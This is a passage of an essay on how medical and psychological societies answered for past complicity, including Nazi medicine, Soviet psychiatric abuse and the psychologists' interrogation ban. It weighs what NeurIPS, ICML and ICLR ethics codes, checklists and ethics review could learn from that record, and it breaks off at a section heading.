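# How scientific societies reckoned with past complicity, and what machine learning conferences could adopt

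## What scientific societies and machine learning conferences can do about harmful research

A scientific society is a membership body for a discipline or profession, such as medicine or anthropology. Several societies have had to answer for members who helped governments commit abuses, and sometimes for their own officers, who made it easier to help. Their responses have ranged from a public apology to a ban on a whole kind of work. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, the institutions that matter most to researchers are conferences. The three largest general ones are NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Since 2020 they have tried to prevent harm with impact statements, checklists and ethics review. The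 societies' much longer record can help the conferences consider which of these measures change what researchers do rather than only what they write.

### Complicity and reckoning

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else carries out, whether by taking part, lending expertise, giving approval or keeping silent. Lepora and Goodin, writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, distinguish it from two other kinds of involvement. People who commit a wrong together are joint principals rather than accomplices, and each bears full responsibility. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong long past, is not complicit. Complicity is a secondary contribution that helped the wrong along or could have done so. Its degree depends on how close the contribution was to the wrong, how often it occurred and whether anyone could reverse it.

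Silence is hard to classify as complicity because, as Lepora and Goodin allow, some people who deliberately overlook a wrong contribute nothing to it. It is easier to count as complicity when an objection had some chance of making a difference, and a professional association's objection has that chance more often than a single member's.

Hans-Joachim Sewering, a German physician, is a clear example of complicity. During the Nazi era he referred children to a centre where staff killed patients under the name of euthanasia. He later became president of the German Medical Association. *Apologising for Nazi medicine* (Kolb, Weindling and colleagues, 2012) describes how reluctantly the association's journal disclosed the evidence against him.

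A reckoning is a society's official attempt to establish its part in a past wrong and answer for it. A society can do one without the other, by commissioning a history but never apologising, or by apologising before anyone has examined the records. When the German Medical Association finally apologised in May 2012, Kolb and colleagues welcomed the declaration but insisted that an apology needs full disclosure of the evidence behind it.

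### The mechanisms

Ten mechanisms cover most of what societies and conferences have tried.

- Apology. The society states in public that it or its members did wrong and asks for forgiveness. The German declaration of 2012, which CBS News quoted, held many doctors under the Nazis guilty of "scores of human rights violations". Frank Schneider, then president of the German psychiatric association, had made a similar plea to victims and their relatives in a speech of November 2010, from which *Psychiatry during National Socialism* quotes.
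- Commissioned inquiry. The society hires outsiders to go through its records and report. The American Psychological Association's board did so over psychologists' part in interrogations after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The result was the report by Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, all of them lawyers at the firm Sidley Austin.
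- Code of ethics. The society writes down what it expects of members, usually as principles that leave room for judgment.
- Disciplinary hearing. A panel hears a complaint against a member and decides on a penalty. Its worth depends on who runs it: as Sutton (2015), in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*, relates, the inquiry found that the association had improperly handled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists.
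- Bright-line ban. The society forbids a named activity outright and leaves nothing to decide case by case. In August 2015 the psychologists' governing council voted 156 to 1 to bar members from national security interrogations, with seven abstentions and one recusal, by the count of Rhodes (2015), in *APA votes 156-1 to end psychologists' participation in interrogation*.
- Expulsion. The member loses membership, though usually not the licence to practise, which as a rule comes from a public authority.
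- Loss of certification. Where a professional body certifies specialists, it can withdraw the certificate. Employers often ask for one, so the loss can cost a member work.
- Publication condition. A journal or conference will not publish a paper until its authors meet a requirement, such as proof that participants consented. A new one at NeurIPS applies to datasets. In its May newsletter NeurIPS (2026) told authors in its Evaluations and Datasets track to supply "Responsible AI" metadata in a Croissant file, a standard machine-readable description of a dataset.
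- Review before the work starts. A committee examines the plan of a study and can change it or refuse it while that still matters. Universities do this for research on people through institutional review boards.
- Statement or checklist. Authors describe the possible social consequences of their work (an impact statement) or answer a fixed list of questions when they submit.

### What each kind of body can reach

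A society has members, a code that applies to them throughout their careers, journals and, in some professions, a role in certification. It can therefore regulate conduct that never leads to a publication. For example, the 2015 ban covers a psychologist who advises an interrogator, even if the psychologist never writes a paper about it.

A conference's authors may submit one year and not the next, and its main power is the decision to publish. Its chairs change every year, and each new team has a few months to apply rules it did not write, so the rules can go out of date. ICLR promised to review its Code of Ethics regularly, at first every year, but the page still gives August 2020 as the date of the last review.

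A conference's power to refuse a paper is also limited, because the authors have finished the study before the conference first sees it. They may already have posted it online as a preprint, which all three conferences permit, and after a rejection they can send it to another venue. ICLR even publishes every submission, accepted or not, along with its reviews. A refusal on ethical grounds hurts the authors' careers, because the field hires and promotes people based on their publications, but it doesn't keep the method from anyone who wants to use it.

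Conferences have some penalties beyond rejection. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook says that a breach of the Code of Ethics may lead to removal from the reviewing system, withdrawal of the paper's published status, a report to sister conferences and home institutions, and sanctions at later editions. This list closely follows the handbook's penalties for collusion between authors and reviewers, and even mentions "the colluding parties", so its drafters may have been thinking more of cheating than of harmful research. On the Code's own web page, NeurIPS reserves only the right to reject papers. ICML collects the names of people who break its peer review rules, such as those against plagiarism and collusion, and may share them with other conferences and journals on request. Its rules on research ethics include no such list.

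Excluding people altogether is even harder, as NeurIPS found in March 2026. It announced that it would refuse papers from researchers at any institution under United States sanctions, a far wider group than it already excluded. The motive was legal compliance, not research ethics. Baptista reported for Reuters that the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications to fund members' travel to NeurIPS, and the conference soon withdrew the policy, called it an error and apologised. A society that expels one member rarely risks losing many others from the same country, but a conference depends on authors who can submit their work elsewhere.

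### The conference rules of 2026

NeurIPS has added ethics rules in stages. It required a broader-impact section in 2020. In 2021 it moved to a checklist and published guidance on what counts as an ethical problem, as *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* explains (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021). Its Code of Ethics dates to April 2023, according to *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2024).

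The Code covers harms that arise in the research itself and harms that come later, when someone uses the results. Its requirements for the first kind are fairly concrete. Authors must pay crowd workers at least the local minimum wage, follow their institution's procedure for research on people, and stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. For the second kind, the Code mostly tells researchers to consider or communicate risks, under headings such as discrimination, surveillance and the environment. Some of its rules are close to absolute. NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity, and it does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal. "Primary goal" still leaves room for judgment, since researchers who develop a method for spotting vehicles from the air can describe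 their goal as better object detection.

Every submission must also include the checklist. NeurIPS (2026) puts the checklist's 16 questions in its paper template, and the chairs reject without review any paper that omits them. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" with a sentence or two of justification, and the answers are published with the paper. Most questions concern reproducibility and documentation. Others cover conformity with the Code, positive and negative social impacts, safeguards on risky releases, crowd workers' pay and review board approval. Answering "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. For the question about the Code, the instructions define "N/A" to mean that the authors have not reviewed it.

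Authors no longer have to include a section on broader impacts. They should still consider negative impacts and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counts towards the page limit.

Ethics review starts when a technical reviewer or an area chair (a senior reviewer who oversees a group of papers) flags a submission for a possible breach of the Code. Ethics reviewers, whom the conference recruits separately, then comment on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. In 2026 each took up to five papers, and the main review period lasted two weeks in July. Only the program committee, made up of the technical reviewers and chairs, decides whether to accept or reject a paper, according to the call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS (2021) set the same limit when it introduced the checklist. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds,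 whatever its scientific quality. In past cases they gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

Technical reviewers can also respond to ethical problems through their ordinary scores, though this gets less attention. On the NeurIPS scale from 1 to 6, a reviewer can give the lowest score for "unaddressed ethical considerations", and the two highest scores require that a paper have none.

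ICML formally asks more of every author. Each paper needs an impact statement in its own section, outside the page limit, but authors who see nothing unusual to report may copy a stock statement that mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can advise but cannot reject papers. ICML is more lenient on weapons. On its *Research Ethics* page, it expects papers on weapons applications to discuss the risks thoughtfully but does not refuse them outright.

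ICLR's 2027 guidelines require all authors to read its Code of Ethics and confirm at submission that they have done so. ICLR only recommends an ethics statement, of at most one page, for papers that raise an ethical concern, but it requires a statement on the use of AI tools. It describes the Code as a set of principles, not prescriptive rules, but reserves the right to reject work at any point for violating it.

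### Four levels of change

A mechanism can have an effect at four levels. Suppose a team has built a face-recognition system from photographs collected on the web, and a conference flags the team's paper.

Authors can change a paper's wording by adding a sentence to say that governments could misuse the system for surveillance. They can change its content, for instance by reporting how error rates differ between groups of people or by cutting a figure that shows an identifiable face. They can change how they do the research by seeking consent, discarding photographs, retraining the system or restricting who can download it. They can also change which projects they take on, by dropping the system or turning down the job or grant that called for it.

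Only changes to procedure or project choice are substantive, because only these alter what researchers do to or for other people. The line between paper and procedure can blur. An error analysis belongs to the paper if researchers only report it, but it changes the procedure if it leads them to replace their training data. Box-ticking is meeting a requirement in form without changing the conduct it was meant to change. Copying ICML's stock statement is box-ticking when the paper presents a surveillance tool, but not when the paper has no particular consequences to discuss.

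The test applies to societies as well. A new clause in a code changes only the wording until some member acts differently because of it. A ban on taking part in interrogations is meant to change which projects members choose, but the vote alone doesn't prove that any member stopped taking part.

### Why proof is hard to find

People who know the most about past wrongdoing often have reason to hide it. Kolb and colleagues describe how leaders of the German medical profession treated presenting evidence as a breach of collegiality. Junior doctors who read old records in hospital cellars risked their careers, and privacy law helped keep the files closed. The American Psychological Association acknowledged in a 2015 email to its members, *COR Action Regarding Interrogations*, that some of its officials had coordinated with Defense Department psychologists, which nobody had disclosed before the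 inquiry.

Conferences keep secrets for a more respectable reason, to protect authors from suspicion. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers that go to ethics review. Authors decide whether the ethics review of an accepted paper becomes public, and the reviews of a rejected paper stay closed unless its authors open them. Outsiders therefore cannot count the papers that went to ethics review, and can hardly ever see one that it stopped. ICLR is easier to study because its reviews are public.

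It is also hard to isolate the effect of a code or checklist, because it applies to all of a society's members or a conference's authors at once, leaving no similar group without it. Researchers can compare conduct before and after, but other things change in the meantime. ICML's ethics page mentions a European Union ban, in force since February 2025, on systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. If ICML received fewer papers on such systems, the ban would explain the drop at least as well as the conference's own measures. If NeurIPS received fewer papers on weapons, researchers might have sent them elsewhere. Kolb and colleagues suspect that the German medical association delayed its apology for some 65 years so that the older generation could die with its honour intact. A change of generation could then explain both the apology and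 any change in doctors' attitudes, without one having caused the other.

A conference could avoid part of this problem by testing an ethics requirement in an experiment. The NeurIPS program chairs already run randomized experiments on reviewing, with approval from a review board. In the one planned for 2026, reviewers can use a language model on some of their papers but not others. The chairs could use the same design for an ethics requirement.

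Even a good experiment on submitted papers would miss researchers who decide against a harmful project, because they write no paper about it and usually nobody records the decision. Sentences added to papers, by contrast, are easy to count in public proceedings. There is therefore likely to be much more evidence on how these mechanisms affect the wording of papers than on how they affect the choice of project, whatever their real effects.

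## Apologies and historical inquiries in medicine and psychiatry

Historians have supplied most of the evidence on medical apologies, drawing on patient files, party records and private letters. These documents can show who signed an order and who later blocked an inquiry, but they are less useful for judging whether an apology changed what doctors did afterwards. Germany has the fullest record, from a criminal trial in 1946 to a resolution by the doctors' assembly in 2024.

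### The Doctors' Trial and the Nuremberg Code

On 9 December 1946, an American military tribunal in Nuremberg began trying 23 leading physicians and administrators, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The case covered experiments on camp prisoners and the killing of people with disabilities. The judges' verdict in August 1947 included a set of principles for experiments on people, which require the subject's voluntary consent and let the subject end the experiment at any time. People began calling these principles the Nuremberg Code only in about 1963.

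The principles of the Nuremberg Code predate the trial's verdict. In a conference volume, *Medical Ethics in the 70 Years after the Nuremberg Code* (Czech, Druml and Weindling, 2018), the historian Paul Weindling traces them to Andrew Ivy, a Chicago physiologist whom the American Medical Association had nominated as a government adviser on Nazi research. Ivy presented a draft in Paris in the summer of 1946, months before the trial opened. The draft required experimenters to use only volunteers, to warn them of the hazards, to base their work on the results of animal experiments, and not to proceed if they had reason to expect death or disabling injury. Ivy also wanted to protect research, and he warned the Paris meeting that publicity about the camps could turn the public against all experiments on people.

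Survivors did as much as the experts to bring about the Nuremberg Doctors' Trial. In March 1945 liberated prisoner doctors at Auschwitz called on the Allies to try those responsible, and former prisoners later answered radio appeals for witnesses. The German medical profession, whose members were on trial, therefore contributed very little to the Nuremberg Code.

### The rule that already existed

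In 1931, before the Nazis took power, the Reich Ministry of the Interior issued guidelines on human experiments, including a paragraph on consent. Volker Roelcke, a historian of medicine at Giessen, shows in the 2018 volume that the guidelines stayed in force throughout the Nazi period and in West Germany until the early 1960s. They spelled out what existing law expected of physicians but were not themselves a statute. Julius Moses, a physician and member of parliament, called in 1932 for a law against harmful experiments, after some 90 children had died in a tuberculosis immunisation programme in Lübeck. The proposal lapsed when the Nazis came to power, according to *German doctors apologise for the crimes perpetrated by Nazi doctors* (Weisz, 2013).

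Doctors experimented on prisoners while a consent rule was in force, so the lack of a written rule cannot explain the crimes. In the interview *Medizin im Nationalsozialismus und im Holocaust*, Roelcke (2025) describes the camps and the hospitals of occupied territories as "de-regulated" spaces where researchers could ignore the rules that bound them elsewhere. A commission of historians and physicians convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* also points to a change in what doctors believed. In *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust*, Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) found that doctors under Nazism kept a kind of medical ethics, but one that put the health of the German people above that of the individual patient and excluded vast numbers of people from the German people on eugenic and racial grounds. Such a change can leave a code protecting almost nobody,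 even if its wording stays the same.

The best evidence that the 1931 guidelines had some hold on researchers is how much some of them wanted to be rid of the rules after the war. In May 1949 Heinrich Hörlein, who had directed pharmaceutical research at the chemical company IG Farben, wrote to Paul Martini, professor of internal medicine at Bonn. A court had recently acquitted Hörlein of involvement in camp experiments. Martini's textbook recommended blind trials, in which patients take a drug without knowing it, and Hörlein pointed out that the guidelines' paragraph on consent did not allow this. He added that, fortunately, the court had not known of the guidelines. Martini agreed that the paragraph was a trap for clinical research, but advised waiting, because after the Nazi years the public would react badly to attempts to loosen it.

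In the mid-1950s, a survey unpublished at the time found that an overwhelming majority of paediatrics professors wanted the guidelines revised. West Germany's 1961 Pharmaceuticals Act then required no clinical trials before a company sold a new drug, so manufacturers could avoid the strict consent rules altogether. Roelcke cautions that nobody has established how much the two men's exchange influenced the law. Still, the letters show that four years after the Allies liberated the camps, with no sign of an apology from the profession, fear of a court and of public opinion protected the rule for a while.

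Medical bodies preferred to write their own texts. In June 1947, while the Nuremberg doctors' trial was still running, delegates of the West German chambers of physicians adopted a pledge with explicit limits on sterilisation, euthanasia and experiments. The pledge did not make the patient's health the doctor's supreme concern, as the core sentence of the World Medical Association's 1948 Declaration of Geneva did, and the Declaration soon superseded it. The World Medical Association, a federation of national societies, kept its distance from Nuremberg. Paul Cibrie, the French doctor who led its work on ethics, held that judges should deal with crimes and doctors with ethics. Christian Bonah and Florian Schmaltz, also in the 2018 volume, found no direct reference to the Nuremberg Code in the nine years Cibrie served there.

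Survivors had asked the new federation for a harsher measure. At its first assembly in 1947, a Jewish delegation unsuccessfully demanded that it refuse German doctors membership for a generation, arguing that even those who had committed no crimes had known of them and kept quiet.

### Four decades of denial

In the late 1940s the forerunner of the German Medical Association blamed a group of 350 criminal doctors and declared the rest of the profession innocent. Some forty years later Karsten Vilmar, then the association's president, put the number at no more than 400. According to Roelcke, such figures went with a story that politics had forced itself on a healthy profession, so doctors should defend their independence from the state. The association's leaders used this story whenever they wanted to resist health policies, which gave them a practical reason to keep it.

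Colleagues attacked people who contradicted it. Alexander Mitscherlich, a physician, and Fred Mielke, his assistant, had observed the trial for the German doctors' own commission and published its documents. Colleagues reviled them as traitors, according to MDedge's *German society for internal medicine reappraises its Nazi history*. As late as 1973, when the chair of the internists' annual congress planned a talk by Mitscherlich, a prominent internist threatened that members would keep the room locked. In 1986, Hartmut Hanauske-Abel, a young paediatrician in Mainz, published an article in *The Lancet* about the profession under Nazism and the silence afterwards. Leading doctors accused him of dishonouring the profession, and Vilmar replied that nobody should defame doctors collectively.

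Roelcke credits medical students, younger doctors and people at marginal institutions with breaking the silence. They began historical research in the 1980s, and professional historians followed. When the German Medical Association refused in the early 1990s to pay for an edition of the trial documents, the psychiatrist Klaus Dörner appealed to individual doctors instead. Kolb and colleagues recount that hundreds gave money, and the edition appeared in 1999.

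Meanwhile, researchers were still using the victims' remains. Heinrich Gross, one of the doctors at an institution in Vienna where staff murdered up to 789 children, took charge of their preserved brains in the early 1950s. He built a career in neuropathology on them and published dozens of papers, some with leading colleagues. The remains were not buried until 2002. In Germany, some university departments used the bodies of Nazi victims until at least 1990. Silence in these cases protected reputations and also let a wrong continue that an inquiry in the 1960s could have stopped.

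Outside pressure could force a result even while the German association resisted. In September 1992 the World Medical Association chose Hans-Joachim Sewering as its next president, although the magazine *Der Spiegel* had published evidence against him in 1978. The evidence included an order he had signed sending Babette Fröwis, aged 14, to the Eglfing-Haar asylum, where staff killed her in 1943 with repeated doses of a sedative. Gerrit Hohendorf, who studied the patient files for the 2018 volume, counts nine patients whom Sewering sent there, five of whom died. Hohendorf finds it implausible that Sewering knew nothing, as he claimed, but also rejects the picture of him as a typical Nazi war criminal.

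The German association called the accusations a smear campaign, and Vilmar argued that Sewering must be presumed innocent until convicted. In January 1993 the American Medical Association drafted a protest, the World Jewish Congress threatened to call on national associations to leave the federation, and the US Justice Department announced that it wanted to bar Sewering from entering the country. He withdrew two days after the announcement to spare the federation a boycott.

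None of this amounted to a reckoning. The German assembly declared the matter settled, and the World Medical Association elected Vilmar its treasurer the same year. In 2008 the German internists' professional association gave Sewering its highest decoration. When he died in June 2010, Vilmar and another former president wrote an obituary that left out the Nazi years, and about 80 historians, doctors and psychotherapists signed a protest. According to the Lancet Commission, the World Medical Association had not apologised for backing Sewering as of 2023.

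### The apologies of 2001, 2010 and 2012

German researchers apologised before German doctors did. At a symposium in June 2001, Hubert Markl, president of the Max Planck Society, a research organisation, spoke to eight survivors of concentration camp experiments. He acknowledged the society's guilt for its predecessor's part in such research and promised a thorough history. Eva Mozes Kor, who had survived Josef Mengele's experiments on twins at Auschwitz, had pressed for an apology. Since 2017 the society has funded research into the collections of victims' brain tissue that its institutes inherited.

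Psychiatry was the discipline most deeply involved in the killings, but its association did not apologise until Frank Schneider's speech in November 2010. It then revoked the honorary memberships of former expert consultants to T4, the programme under which doctors selected psychiatric patients for killing, and paid for detailed histories of its conduct under Nazism and after the war. These steps changed the association's own records, but 65 years after the war they could not affect anyone's medical practice.

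The general medical profession needed prompting from outside its leadership. The Nuremberg branch of a doctors' peace organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, drafted a petition with three historians, and 42 doctors and historians endorsed it. Kolb and colleagues, who were among the endorsers, report that the German Medical Assembly, the annual meeting of the German Medical Association, adopted the text word for word. The delegates passed it unanimously and without abstentions on 23 May 2012, according to the Rheinisches Ärzteblatt's *Nürnberger Erklärung des Deutschen Ärztetages* (2012). The assembly had also been unanimous in 1996, when it praised the doctors who resisted as its model.

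The Deutscher Ärztetag's *Nürnberger Erklärung* (2012), known in English as the Nuremberg Declaration, broke with the old account by acknowledging that the initiative for the gravest abuses had come from doctors, not politicians, and that leaders of the profession and its specialist societies had taken part. The delegates asked the victims and their descendants for forgiveness. They also pledged to press the profession's bodies to support further research with funding and unrestricted access to archives. They did not specify an amount, a deadline or anyone to monitor the pledge, and they did not promise the victims compensation.

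After the war, victims of forced sterilisation who asked for hormone treatment and for surgery to restore their fertility received these only if they could pay. Kolb and colleagues add that the profession generally failed to give victims recognition or support.

George Weisz, a Sydney surgeon whose father had been sent to forced labour by the Nazis' allies or agents, called the Declaration commendable but a "half measure". He criticised it for not mentioning the disabled children whom doctors killed in special hospitals, the Roma prisoners infected with a facial gangrene, or the Polish, Russian and British prisoners used in experiments. The word "Holocaust" does not appear either. The Declaration's total of more than 200,000 murdered patients does include the children. But the petitioners' covering letter, which *German Medical Association Issues Apology* (2012) reprints in English, supports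 his wider complaint about omissions. The letter mentions the expulsion of Jewish doctors and the use of slave labour in hospitals, and the Declaration mentions neither.

The promises proved hard to trace. The Lancet Commission notes that critics have questioned whether the association kept them, and Roelcke, Hildebrandt and Seidelman (2021) titled a letter to *The Lancet* *The German Medical Association's hesitant dealing with the Nazi past*. Two of the three belonged to the commission, and Roelcke had signed the 2012 petition, so they knew the matter well but were also parties to the dispute. The association helps fund a research prize on doctors under Nazism, which was awarded for the tenth time in November 2025 (Bundeszahnärztekammer, *10. Herbert-Lewin-Preis*, 2025). But the prize has existed since 2006 (Bundesärztekammer, *Herbert-Lewin-Preis 2023*, 2023), so it did not result from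 the apology.

The best evidence that the apologies changed something comes from other societies. Roelcke relates that leaders of medical institutions had long feared that examining the past would damage their reputation. The public received the psychiatrists' apology and the Nuremberg Declaration well, which showed that the fear was unfounded, and many specialist societies then began histories of their own. The explanation is plausible because it identifies a motive that changed. But it comes from a participant, and the passing of the wartime generation and decades of work by historians would also have encouraged such histories.

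### Teaching as a substitute for regulation

The German Medical Assembly returned to the subject in *Never again is now* (2024). Delegates described the profession under Nazism as "deeply guilty", called on all physicians to oppose racism, antisemitism and discrimination, and reaffirmed a World Medical Association declaration on racism in medicine. The resolution contains no duty that a chamber could enforce, and it does not return to the money or archives of 2012. It may encourage doctors who are already inclined to speak up, but it would be hard to tell whether a doctor had broken it.

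The Lancet Commission's proposals are more specific. Its 20 members want every training programme for health professionals worldwide to teach the history of medicine under Nazism, and they want accreditation bodies to require it. A school that ignored the requirement could then face trouble with its accreditor. They also call for a public digital library of teaching materials, an international professional association for the field, and research by medical institutions into their own past. They want the teaching to go beyond facts and make students reflect on what they would do under pressure, an approach the commission calls "history-informed professional identity formation".

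One survey found that only 16% of medical schools in the United States and Canada mentioned doctors' role in the Holocaust in ethics classes, as *Teaching the Holocaust in Nursing Schools* reports, and few Australian schools taught it. Since the Lancet commission published its report, the Association of American Medical Colleges has listed it as a teaching resource. German and Spanish editions followed in November 2025, according to MedUni Vienna's *The Lancet Commission on Medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (2025). Both steps make the material easier to use, but neither requires schools to teach it.

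The commission says it is convinced that studying this history can help professionals resist, but concedes that people do not learn from history automatically. The strongest support for its view is that a few doctors refused to apply the sterilisation law or to cooperate in killing patients, and the regime rarely punished them. A student who learns this can no longer use the excuse, which defendants relied on after the war, of having had no choice. Researchers could study whether graduates who know this history refuse more often only where someone actually gives an improper order.

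### Two American apologies

American societies have apologised for racism within their own profession. In 2005 the American Medical Association convened an independent panel to study its treatment of Black doctors. The association apologised in July 2008, the month its journal published the panel's history. In 1870 the association had refused to seat delegates from a racially integrated society in Washington, and for almost a century afterwards it let state and county societies turn Black doctors away. Many hospitals admitted only county society members to their staff, so exclusion deprived these doctors of patients and training.

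In 1968, after the civil rights laws, the American Medical Association gave itself the power to expel societies that discriminated. It apologized 40 years later, in 2008, and said it would keep working to bring more minority doctors into medicine and into its own ranks. Ten years after the apology, about 5% of American physicians were Black, compared with about 13% of the population. Schooling, the cost of study and admissions policies all affect that share, so it is weak evidence about whether the apology worked.

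In January 2021 the board of the American Psychiatric Association apologised to Black, Indigenous and other people of colour for psychiatry's support of structural racism, including abusive treatment and experimentation. In the 2022 edition of its diagnostic manual, the association replaced "racial" with "racialized" in many places and dropped "Caucasian". Editors had begun preparing that edition before the apology, and these are changes to wording. A harder test is whether diagnosis changes. Many studies have found that American psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia far more often in Black patients than in white ones. If the apology changed practice, that gap should narrow, and faster than in countries whose psychiatrists made no such apology.

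### What an apology is for

The delay explains much of why the evidence that apologies affect conduct is weak. The German doctors who apologised in 2012 had not killed patients, and almost nobody who had was still in practice. Weisz considers the present generation guiltless. An apology that late cannot deter the perpetrators, and it could affect their successors only through something that lasts, such as a rule, a course or an open archive.

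The apology's defenders can reply that an apology is addressed to the victims and settles what the institution will admit, and that it was never meant to deter misconduct. Arthur Caplan, an American bioethicist quoted by CBS News in 2012, valued the German apology because it put responsibility where it belonged and ended attempts to deny what had happened. On this view, asking whether the Nuremberg Declaration reduced misconduct makes no more sense than asking whether a memorial did. Preventing harm is the job of enforceable measures, such as the research review boards that American law required after the Tuskegee syphilis study.

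The reply is fair but incomplete, because survivors have asked for more than a statement. Jona Laks, another of the Mengele twins, spoke at the Max Planck Society's symposium in 2001. She declined to forgive, because the dead had given her no authority to do so, and she warned the society's leaders against clearing up the crimes in order to forget them. She asked them to go on remembering, a demand on future conduct that an institution can meet or fail to meet. Since 2015 the German National Academy of Sciences has hosted a database in which Weindling's team records the victims of Nazi experiments. Rules on medical confidentiality and archives had kept the names of murdered patients secret for decades, so each name researchers recover is a change anyone can verify.

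## Soviet psychiatry and American psychologists in interrogations

The German apologies came decades too late to stop the abuses. In two other cases, a professional body acted while practitioners were still doing the work that critics objected to. The World Psychiatric Association, a federation of national societies, confronted Soviet psychiatrists who confined healthy dissidents in hospitals. The American Psychological Association forbade psychologists to take part in interrogating terrorism suspects, after years of helping them do so. In both cases, we can compare what practitioners did before and after the association's vote.

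### Dissidents in Soviet hospitals

In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet prosecutors and the security police sent more and more dissidents to psychiatric hospitals. *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR*, a 1990 report by Human Rights Watch's Helsinki Watch group, describes the usual procedure. The police arrested someone for anti-Soviet agitation or slandering the state. Psychiatrists, usually at the Serbsky Institute of Forensic Psychiatry in Moscow, examined the prisoner and found them mentally unfit for trial. A court then held a perfunctory hearing in the prisoner's absence and ordered indefinite detention in a special hospital under the Ministry of Internal Affairs. The prosecutors did not have to prove a case, and the hospital could control the prisoner with drugs.

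The diagnosis was often "sluggish schizophrenia", a concept that the leading Soviet psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky developed to describe a supposedly latent form of the illness. Some of his followers counted "exaggerated religious belief" and "excessive valuation of the West" among its symptoms, so a psychiatrist could apply the diagnosis to almost any critic of the government. Hundreds of dissidents went through this system, and a larger number of ordinary people were hospitalized because a boss or spouse wanted to be rid of them.

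Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident who had been held in psychiatric detention, leaked the forensic reports to the Western press in 1971 and asked psychiatrists to discuss them at their next world congress. The World Psychiatric Association met in Mexico City that year but did not take up the subject.

### Honolulu, 1977

The World Psychiatric Association condemned Soviet abuse of psychiatry at its next congress, held in Honolulu in 1977. In an internal memo of September 1976, Soviet officials had warned that hostile organisers meant to secure an open condemnation there shortly before the 60th anniversary of the October Revolution (Bukovsky Archive, *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response*, 2017). Officials later reported that the Soviet delegation had lobbied countries including Mexico, Nigeria and India after it arrived (Bukovsky Archive, *World Psychiatric Congress*, 2017). The Soviet government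 evidently cared about the association's opinion, as it must for any pressure to work.

The delegates in Honolulu approved the Declaration of Hawaii, the first international code of ethics for psychiatrists, which forbade them to use their professional powers to maltreat people. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* traces the need for such a code to the Soviet cases, but the Declaration did not mention the Soviet Union. The delegates also passed a British resolution censuring the Soviets, by 90 votes to 88. According to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Left WPA Under Expulsion Threat*, the Polish and Romanian delegates stayed away from that vote, and the resolution would probably have failed if they had opposed it. An American proposal for a committee to review complaints from any country passed by 121 to 66.

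The vote margins suggest that agreeing on a general principle was much easier than accusing a member. Some Western delegations feared that the Soviet society would leave and that the association would lose standing. Some members of the American Psychiatric Association also objected to "alienating our Soviet colleagues".

The censure did not protect the people who had supplied the evidence. A small group in Moscow, the Working Committee Against Psychiatric Abuse for Political Purposes, had sent the congress an appeal. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Working Committee Against Psychiatric Abuse for Political Purposes*, over four years the police arrested every member except Irina Kaplun, who had died. The Soviet society, meanwhile, stonewalled the new review committee whenever it asked about a case.

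The Soviet society resigned in January 1983, five months before the next congress in Vienna, and blamed a "slanderous campaign". Bloch (1989), in *Athens and beyond*, considered it virtually certain that the society would have been expelled had it stayed. Melvin Sabshin, then medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, also expected expulsion, but by a close vote. At Vienna the British Royal College of Psychiatrists proposed that the Soviets could return only if they showed "sincere co-operation" and gave concrete evidence that the abuse had lessened.

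### The return in Athens, 1989

For five years the Soviet society showed no interest in meeting those terms. In January 1988 Georgy Morozov, the director of the Serbsky Institute, still called the allegations unfounded, and health officials wanted the association to apologize before they would consider rejoining. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had begun his policies of openness (glasnost) and restructuring (perestroika), and the Soviet press was reporting on psychiatric abuse.

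In early 1989 the Soviet government let a delegation of American psychiatrists and lawyers examine patients. The Soviets had refused to deal with the American Psychiatric Association, so the US State Department arranged the visit with the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The team still included members of the association. Before the visit ended, Soviet hospitals had discharged 17 of the 33 patients still on the team's list. The team interviewed 27 people and concluded that Soviet authorities had detained most of them for political reasons. Of the 15 still in hospital, nine had severe psychotic disorders and six had no mental disorder.

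*Psychiatry Group May Readmit Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that the World Psychiatric Association's executive committee voted 4 to 0 in late March, before these findings were published, to readmit the Soviets provisionally. The decision was subject to approval by the full assembly in Athens that October. The Americans published their report in July, after many national societies had already decided how to vote.

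In Athens, Semyon Gluzman, a Kiev psychiatrist once imprisoned for speaking out, argued against the official Soviet delegation in front of the delegates. The Soviet psychiatrists denied everything. Yury Reshetov, a Foreign Ministry official who was in effect running their delegation, at first allowed only that abuse "could have taken place". Western doctors told him that the Soviet society would not be readmitted unless it acknowledged the abuse. He then agreed to a statement that earlier political conditions had created an environment in which psychiatric abuse "occurred for non-medical, including political, reasons". The Soviet society also sent a letter withdrawing its charge of slander, which helped to win over the British.

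The assembly voted 291 to 45, with 19 abstentions, to readmit the society on conditions. The world association would inspect Soviet psychiatry within a year, and if political abuse continued, a special assembly would consider suspension. The Soviets also agreed to a review of victims' cases. Delegates admitted the small Independent Psychiatric Association from Moscow without conditions. Anatoly Koryagin, a psychiatrist who had gone to prison for defending the patients, resigned from the world association rather than share it with Soviet "criminals".

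### Exclusion or glasnost

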